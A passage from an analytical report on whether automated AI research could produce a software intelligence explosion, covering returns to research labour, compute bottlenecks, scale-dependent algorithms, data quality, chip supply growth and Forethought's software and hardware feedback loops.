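Training time is another obstacle. The largest runs take months, and any fixed delay per generation rules out singular growth. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut the next run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. This works only if each generation brings a large enough gain to do both.

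### A simulation with a limit on software

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a simulation for Forethought based on this work. They treat compute as a separate input from labour, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and give each input an exponent of one half. With compute fixed, the relevant number is the return to doubling labour alone, which is half of λ/β. We call this number r_L to distinguish it from r. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is for r_L.

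Each simulated run draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to labour alone, r_L | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With the median exponents, the extra workers speed up progress 2.8-fold and the extra thinking speed 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. Speed counts for more because parallel workers duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden settled on a more cautious median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easy improvements.

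They say this AI is probably closer to a superhuman coder, with weaker research taste, than to a superhuman researcher. They cite *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, whose forecasters expected a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder and a 417-fold speed-up from a superhuman researcher. Both numbers are guesses, but the forecasters clearly expected most of the gain to come from abilities other than coding.

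Davidson and Houlden reach the median r_L of 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because a better-trained AI is smarter as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments isn't growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can't try ideas at new hardware scales. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

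Sustained acceleration therefore depends heavily on the AI getting smarter. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only improvements that let the same chips run more copies, and get an r_L of 1 to 2. Applying the same two proportional cuts for fixed compute, which that figure leaves out, lowers it to about 0.4 to 0.8, even before returns worsen. On these numbers, adding more AI researchers of the same skill would not sustain an acceleration, but adding better ones might.

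Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit on software by comparing AI with people. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations and suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. The brain, for instance, has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, counting one a second, far fewer than developers would use to train a language model of that size. They call how far software is from the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

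Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r_L − 1)) times as long as the one before. At the median values of p and r_L, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. The simulation also lowers r_L steadily to zero at the limit, so a run that starts with r_L at 1.2 stops accelerating about a sixth of the way there, when r_L falls to 1.

Davidson and Houlden report how often a run compresses several years of overall AI progress, at the recent rate, into a short period. They assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software improvement. As a simple check, the last column below gives the share of draws in which the initial speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

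| Progress | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, acceleration hardly changes the odds, because the runs that speed up roughly balance those that slow down. The headline figure of about 60% mostly reflects the one-off gain from automating research. Self-sustaining acceleration matters more over four months, when it doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for every run that reaches ten years' progress.

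Adding the time needed to retrain models changes the results by at most two percentage points. In a version where AI gradually takes over research, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also assumes a higher r_L and more room for improvement.

### Two 32-fold limits

The simulation rests on an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1 between labour and experimental compute. A more general formula allows other values:

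R = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

R is research output, K is now experimental compute, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how important compute is. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) used this formula, with R as the pace of software progress.

Suppose a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, and K and L both start at 1, so that R = 1. If labour grows while compute stays fixed, the compute term stays at 0.5 and the labour term, 0.5L^(−0.2), shrinks from 0.5 towards zero. The bracket therefore falls from 1 towards 0.5, and R rises towards 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Adding more or better AI researchers cannot raise output on those chips above that limit.

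The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so the same limit applies in reverse. If the researchers stay the same while their compute grows without limit, the compute term shrinks toward zero and output again approaches 32 times its starting level. In this version of "compute alone", people keep doing the research and get more chips. At 3.3-fold growth a year, four years would give them about 119 times the compute but raise their output only about sixfold. Raising both inputs together has no such limit, since a thousand times as much of each yields a thousand times the output.

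The limits match only because a = 0.5. With a = 2/3, unlimited labour raises output at most 7.6-fold and unlimited compute 243-fold.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

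At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = K^a L^(1−a). Every doubling of labour then multiplies output by the same factor, 2^(1−a), however scarce compute is. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term grows without limit and output eventually rises in proportion to labour. In both cases, adding compute alone can also raise output without limit.

Even without the limit, more compute alone doesn't cause an explosion. If the supply of chips for a fixed human staff grows exponentially at a steady rate, research input also grows at a steady rate, and by Jones's law the growth rate of A settles at a constant. Growth accelerates only if better algorithms feed back into research.

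Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI researchers provide enough feedback on fixed chips:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | (1−a)λ greater than β |
| Above 1 | λ greater than β |

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because even a constant human staff would then produce an explosion. The middle condition is the same as r_L > 1, and it is sensitive to a, the weight on compute. With Davidson and Houlden's median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r_L is 1.2 if a is one half, but 0.8 if a is two thirds.

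### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company minimizing its research costs should buy more compute per researcher, by an amount that depends on σ. If the relative price halves, compute per researcher should rise sixfold at σ = 2.58, double at σ = 1 and stay the same at σ = 0.

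Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 yearly observations. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories had shifted their spending towards it. On this evidence, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest runs had grown so much that each near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive relative to wages, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, as a company would if it couldn't replace large experiments with more thinking. If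 σ is zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress needs experiments near the frontier. The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. Denain and Wu also give a much smaller share for OpenAI's final training runs, which makes the ratio look doubtful. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but could distort both results if it changed over time.

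The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). This adjustment makes sense if better algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs, since research compute then gets cheaper faster than chips do. Whitfill and Wu call the result qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that a fixed stock of compute again limits output. With a = 0.5, unlimited labour could then raise output at most about 300-fold.

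Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as alike. Their σ averages over people who choose experiments and people who run them, but chips may replace one group more easily than the other.

### How far the formula can stretch

Epoch AI had used the formula to argue against a software explosion. One study of American manufacturing found a σ of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With a = 0.5, this gives a limit of about sixfold. In Forethought's reply, Davidson accepts that compute could be a serious bottleneck but doubts that evidence from factories shows how serious.

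Davidson's most basic objection is that economists often estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over that range, and as far as he knows, economists use it mainly because it is mathematically convenient. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

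Factory data also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. This difference matters for directing research because *TasteVal* expresses research taste as a multiplier on compute. If that is right, better judgement acts on K in the formula as well as on L. An AI that chose experiments ten times as well would then have the same effect as ten times as many chips, and the limit on labour wouldn't apply to that part of its contribution. However, even perfect selection can help only so much.

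Davidson's strongest argument is that research depends on how many experiments can be run, not on compute itself. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so R doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is greater than 1.

The argument fails if only near-frontier experiments count. When developers use better algorithms to train more capable models, the frontier moves too, and each near-frontier experiment takes as large a share of the chips as before. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of possible near-frontier experiments must therefore have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a very tight bottleneck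 for the world as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single company, since a leading laboratory could have kept up its own experiments by buying a growing share of the chips.

Davidson also thinks the implied limits are too low. He talked to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, such as removing bugs, stopping bad experiments early and learning more from small ones, and he considers a limit below tenfold implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

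A later Epoch AI newsletter gives one reason to raise the estimate of r and one to lower it. Earlier estimates for language models assumed that software improves threefold a year, but the newsletter's author now thinks tenfold is closer. That alone would roughly double r, because tenfold growth contains about twice as many doublings as threefold growth. But existing models also attribute gains to researchers that may have come from larger training runs, since some algorithms help only at large scale. Correcting this would lower r. The author expects strong compute bottlenecks and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. That is within Davidson's range, so the two sides differ less in their odds than in their arguments.

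### Experiments that could settle it

Both sides want better evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly, and Epoch AI suggests observing how software progress changes when researchers run short of compute. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign different compute budgets to comparable teams and measure how much each improves the same training method.

A trial to estimate ρ would have to compare very different compute budgets. With a = 0.5, the formula implies that a team with a tenth of the compute would produce 28% of its former output at ρ = −0.2 and 32% at ρ = 0, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect. With a thousandth of the compute, output would fall to about 1/96 of its former level at ρ = −0.2 and 1/32 at ρ = 0, a threefold difference. Cutting compute is as informative as adding labour, because ρ affects only how output responds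 to the ratio of compute to labour.

A trial that made modest cuts to compute could still measure a, the weight of compute. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having only a tenth of their compute would slow them by 40%. If σ is 1, this implies that a is only about 0.22, and r_L would be well above Davidson and Houlden's median if λ and β stayed the same.

Epoch AI also proposes removing innovations from a modern training method one at a time, at larger scales than before, to measure how much each contributes. Similar experiments could measure the separate contributions of better data and of training after the main run. If most progress came from better data, extra AI workers might make further progress without many large experiments.

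Trials with AI workers will be harder to interpret. METR (2026) considers it very difficult to estimate accurately by experiment how much AI help raises researchers' productivity. Companies can count the extra code, but more code doesn't translate easily into more research.

None of these proposals separates directing research from the rest of the labour. A trial could do so by giving every team the same chips and coding agents, and varying only who chooses the experiments. *TasteVal* already divides the work this way on a single chip. Repeating the comparison with ten, a hundred and a thousand times the compute would show whether better choices become more valuable as chips become plentiful, or whether a large enough budget makes up for poor choices.

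## 2025 to 2026: whether better algorithms depended on growing compute

Simple estimates of the returns to research attribute the whole gain in algorithmic efficiency to researchers. But as the supply of chips grew, so did the researchers' experiments and the models that used the results. Some methods save a much larger share of compute in large models than in small ones, so applying them in a bigger training run raises measured efficiency without any new discovery.

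*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives a simple example. Suppose the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was N times as efficient as its predecessor at 2018 model sizes and is 10N times as efficient at 2025 model sizes. If developers had adopted it in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the usual measurements would still show a tenfold efficiency gain over seven years, or about 39% a year.

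### Slopes measured on eight chips

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much real progress works this way. They started from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual modern components with older ones, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. A newer activation function, which shapes the output of each artificial neuron, made training 1.17 times as efficient. A newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient, and a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, made it 1.67 times as efficient. New schedules for the size of those adjustments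 improved efficiency by less than 5%. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but making all four together gave only a 1.33-fold gain, perhaps because older components work worse in a newer design than in their original one.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading design before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. At about 10¹⁵ operations, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. This advantage grew with compute, but the modern Transformer's advantage over a 2017-style one hardly changed. They extended the trend to the 2023 frontier of about 10²² operations and added published estimates for methods they couldn't test. They also calculated the effect of a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

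Efficiency rose 3,360-fold in total. Scale-dependent changes multiplied it by about 1,270 and all other changes by about 2.6, so 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, depended on growth in compute. At the frontier, efficiency rose 2.1-fold per year, while Ho and colleagues estimated 2.83-fold. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, it rose about 20-fold in a decade, or 35% a year, which is slower than Moore's law.

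The frontier figure depends on a very long extrapolation from experiments that took three days on eight older data-centre chips. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. At that rate, the advantage at the 2023 frontier would be about 5,900-fold, but if the true factor were 2, it would be about 1,300-fold. The revision halved the total from 6,930. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale seems much more reliable than any particular number.

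### Finding a method and seeing its value

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and some small tests. On a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, three methods that work at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Published estimates for the Transformer at large scale range from 10-fold to 50-fold. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past gains depended on compute. That looks too high, because if the Transformer supplied all of the compute-dependent gain, these figures imply 65% to 76% on the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues use. Josephson's team also classified some methods by whether they appeared only in large models, instead of testing them at several sizes.

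One of the examples shows that finding a method can take much less compute than learning that it matters. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a language model needs. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a serious constraint, so it seemed to offer little. It became important only as models grew. Epoch AI makes the same point about reasoning training, which might well have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

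A shortage of chips doesn't stop progress altogether. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on weaker chips than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and with about 9% of the chip-hours. But DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at scale, and it still had far more compute than any researcher had a few years earlier.

Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that experiments now considered small are larger than they used to be. A test on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading laboratory, yet large enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. If so, the growing chip supply made extrapolation easier by allowing tests closer in scale to the final model.

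### Why the yearly estimates disagree

Epoch AI collected several estimates of the yearly growth in efficiency. The table lists them with figures from Gundlach and colleagues and from Patel and Han's 2026 experiment on data, *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
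| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.1-fold | |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ operations | 1.35-fold | |
| Patel and Han, up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The first five rows rely on records of models that companies have released. One method tracks how little compute a model needs to reach a chosen level of capability. With so few models, this method can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on about a fifth of the compute, which implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Statistical models give steadier answers, but some assume that every company has equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated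 growth up to nine times slower.

Measured efficiency gains depend as much on the baseline as on the data. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of ever larger modern Transformers with two older designs. Efficiency grew 63% a year relative to LSTMs but didn't grow relative to a plainer Transformer, because the modern design was twice as efficient as the plainer one at every size. Both figures are correct, but a laboratory can use only the second to judge whether its algorithms are still improving.

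Some estimates also count the same gain twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how such a figure could be inflated. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them reduce the share of their capacity that does useful work from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full value, it counts the recovered capacity twice. A similar problem arises when developers train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

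### Better data

Much of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han combined seven model recipes with seven public collections of training text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes 3.7 times. Using the newest of both made it about 15 times as efficient, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would suggest.

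*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also credits data with the largest part of the cost reduction in nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for about a six-hundredth of the original cost. The essay's rough guess is 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips.

Gains from better data can instead shrink as models grow. Patel and Han point out that a small model benefits a lot from careful filtering because it has little capacity. A large model can tolerate much more low-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model must train on it many times. Researchers who test filtered data only on small models could therefore overestimate how much it would help large ones.

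Their small models also miss one benefit of newer recipes, which is keeping very large training runs stable and within memory limits. This benefit is only useful to someone with enough chips for such a run. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Patel and Han also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements simply by trying them, so this kind of progress might speed up a lot without more chips.

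### What small experiments hide

If a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher gets a thousandth of the compute for experiments. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss how scale-dependent algorithms affect automated researchers with little compute for experiments in Forethought's November podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

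A hypothetical new method saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10¹⁸ operations and 90% in a run of 10²⁴, and its advantage grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Size of run with the old method (operations) | Compute the new method needs for the same result |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 187% |
| 10¹⁷ | 130% |
| 10¹⁸ | 90% |
| 10²⁰ | 43% |
| 10²² | 21% |
| 10²⁴ | 10% |

A researcher who runs a single test of the new method at 10¹⁸ operations sees a small gain, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. Another idea that saves 20% at every scale looks twice as good, so the researcher would sensibly choose it. In the large run, that idea needs eight times as much compute as the new method would have needed.

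Two more tests, at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations, would increase the experiment's compute by only about 11%. The new method is less efficient in both, but its relative efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.44 with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend predicts the 90% saving. The estimate needn't be precise, because a factor of 1.3 or 1.6 would still predict a gain of about 5-fold or 19-fold in the large run, and either is enough to prefer the new method. But the prediction fails if the trend flattens out soon after 10¹⁸ operations.

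With more chips, a laboratory would find the method without this skill. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year for frontier training compute. If the size of the test runs a laboratory could do grew that fast and it kept repeating the comparison, the saving would pass 50% after about two and a half years. Once the laboratory adopted the method, continued growth would raise its measured efficiency by 26% a year with no further discovery.

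### More chips or better predictions

The example fits the view that chips determine how fast researchers make discoveries. Tillman develops this view in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, where each increase in compute makes some algorithms useful that offered little before. Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognize, so compute may replace some research taste. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a terrible version of it would obviously beat an LSTM, since it might still be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, instead of 1,000 times. Somebody would still have to propose and try the design, but wouldn't need especially good judgment to see that it worked.

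Tillman uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 on growing compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain still comes from the Transformer. Tillman doesn't conclude that progress on fixed chips must be slow, because the improvements available at some much higher level of compute could be richer than any so far. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected compute to grow, and might have looked for different ones if the stock of chips had been fixed.

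Alternatively, a better director could predict large-scale results from small tests. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this some support, since eight chips were enough to show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But the researchers already knew which design had won. A director in 2017 would have had to pick it out from many others, including some that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations follow this pattern.

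The 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute is a harder case. In small runs, the gap between the old rule and the new one shrinks as compute grows. It almost disappears at around 10²⁰ operations, then widens to about tenfold at the frontier. A researcher who extrapolated from small tests would have expected no benefit from the change. But the old rule came partly from avoidable mistakes, such as leaving some of the model's parameters out of the count, and a more careful director might have caught them without more compute.

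Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that they do, but guesses that the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. If a company compares its current methods with last quarter's at the same scale, an old method that both versions share adds nothing to measured progress, however much its advantage has grown with scale. Such comparisons remove most of the false credit for old discoveries, but they don't show that researchers would have made the new ones without bigger experiments. Davidson wants companies to publish their measurements. The most useful addition would be a record of what researchers predicted from small runs and how the large runs turned out.

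## 2025 to 2026: what a growing supply of chips can add

Most calculations of a software explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but Epoch AI estimates that the actual stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Forethought says that if compute keeps growing during a software explosion, this "will drive additional progress" beyond its simulated results. That doesn't by itself show that growing compute also makes an explosion more likely.

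### The product of two exponentials

In a 2026 online debate, one writer called that conclusion false. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising. If the chip supply grows 3.3-fold every year, it adds a large but constant amount to the sum, so any rise has to come from A. If A's growth rate keeps rising, effective compute explodes with or without new chips. If A's growth rate is constant, effective compute is the product of two exponentials, which is just another exponential.

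Others replied that more chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, which makes them more likely to find better algorithms. This objection is fair, because the sum shows only that chips don't add to the acceleration directly. They could still add to it by speeding up A.

Jones's law can test this. When AI does all the research, it takes the form

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of A is g = δC^λ A^(λ−β). Let C grow at a constant rate n. More chips push g up. If λ is below β, the rise in A pushes it down, because ideas get harder to find faster than better algorithms add workers. The two effects balance when λn = (β−λ)g, so A settles at a growth rate of

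g = λn/(β−λ).

If the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, n is ln 3.3, or about 1.19. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, A's growth also settles at 3.3-fold a year. With λ = 0.8, g is four times n, so A grows about 119-fold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, A's growth rate would fall towards zero in both cases. The commenters were right that chips matter a lot, but even growth of 119-fold a year is exponential.

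Growth can look like an explosion before it settles. Suppose A starts out growing threefold a year and λ is 0.8. Its annual growth rises to about 8-fold after one year, 24-fold after two and 55-fold after three. After five years, A is about 17 million times its original level, compared with 41 times with a fixed supply of chips. But if full automation first makes progress eight times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's median, A starts out growing about 6,600-fold a year, and its growth then slows towards 119-fold.

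When λ = β, A grows exponentially on a fixed supply of chips and faster than exponentially on a growing one, because its growth rate is δC^λ, which rises as long as C does. If λ and β are both 1, the doubling time of A might fall from 12 months to 3.6 months after one year and 1.1 months after two. A still stays finite at every date.

If λ is above β, the model predicts an explosion even with a fixed supply of chips, and new chips only make it happen sooner. An explosion that would take T years with a fixed supply takes ln(1 + λnT)/(λn) years with a growing supply. With λ = 0.6, this shortens a 20-year wait to 3.8 years, but a one-year wait only to nine months.

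In this model, chips greatly change the pace of growth, but they change the kind of growth only at the border. The border may matter less in practice than in the mathematics. With λ = 0.95 and β = 1, A would settle into exponential growth of about seven billion-fold a year, fast enough to use up even a trillionfold of possible improvement in little more than a year.

### If experiments or people are scarce

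The calculation so far assumes that all the chips go to AI workers, who can choose experiments as well as run them. Research may also need compute for the experiments. Suppose better algorithms don't reduce the compute those experiments need, as would happen if only near-frontier experiments matter. The next table shows how fast A eventually grows if chips grow 3.3-fold a year and β = 1. The last two columns combine labour and experimental compute, with equal weights at σ = 1.

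| λ | AI labour is the only input | Labour and experiments, σ = 1 | Labour and experiments, σ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0.8 | 119-fold | 4.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.9 | 46,000-fold | 7.1-fold | 2.9-fold |

In the last column, AI workers are so plentiful that only the supply of experiments limits progress, and A's growth rate settles at λn/β. If research can't do without experiments, as the commenters argue, then growing compute is essential, but it also speeds up research far less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly warns that limits on the growth of compute or data may slow software progress.

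Growth is slower if people have to direct the research and chips can't easily replace them. A fixed number of directors then limits research input, and the growth rate of A falls towards zero. Effective compute would keep growing, but eventually only about as fast as the supply of chips.

Chip growth also shows no sign of speeding up. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, and the 119-fold increase in the table would become 39-fold. A lower λ would have a similar effect. Extra chips mostly add researchers who work in parallel, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses limits on parallel work as a reason to doubt the simplest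 model of self-improvement.

### Loops that produce more chips

The analysis so far treats n as a constant set outside the model. If AI helps to design and build chips, n could rise as AI improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough.

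| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

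Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three, assuming that nothing like regulation or war interferes. The last row includes only energy captured on Earth, and using all of the Sun's energy would add another factor of 10⁹.

The loops with the best odds also have the longest delays. If the software loop doubled effective compute every three months, a round of factory building that took two years would have to bring a 256-fold increase to keep up. Forethought expects the software loop to come first, partly because of these delays and partly because AI companies can collect data on their own researchers' work. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and on physical experiments that are hard to score automatically.

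Evidence on the supply of parts supports the long delay in production. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the hardware costs of AI video, reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. AI can't gain much more of either by displacing other products, so further growth needs new factories with lead times of several years. The same designers used only about 12% of the advanced logic dies produced, the part of a chip that does the calculations, so AI could still take logic capacity from other products.

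The loops also need different amounts of direction. In the software and chip-technology loops, an AI or people must choose research problems and judge experiments. Making more chips of a known design needs much less direction. If robots can build every part of the supply chain, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, as long as raw materials last. Of the three loops, this comes closest to compute causing its own growth, and it requires no new ideas. But it gives only exponential growth, like the constant n above. Forethought expects growth to accelerate because robot technology would probably improve too, but improving it takes research that an AI or people must direct.

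The owners of the chips, algorithms and factories can decide how to use them, even if AI makes the research choices. Forethought expects the owners of existing chips and algorithms to have most of the control over a software explosion, probably in the United States and possibly within a single company. The chip-technology loop would also depend on firms in places such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. The production loop would involve large parts of industry, which could favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

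Forethought describes several ways events could unfold. A software explosion might improve AI more than a millionfold in effective compute and shorten the delays in the hardware loops before it runs out. Or it might stall after about a thousandfold, with the hardware loops taking over slowly. If neither software nor chip technology can sustain acceleration, progress might continue at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until robots can build factories. It could still become extremely fast after that, because physical limits are so far away. As a theoretical limit, Forethought suggests that effective compute might double every day or so, about 100 times the recent rate, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their brains, within days. Forethought concedes that flexible computer chips might take longer to make than fly brains, so the comparison shows only that physics allows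 such speeds for some kind of computation.

### How weak loops combine

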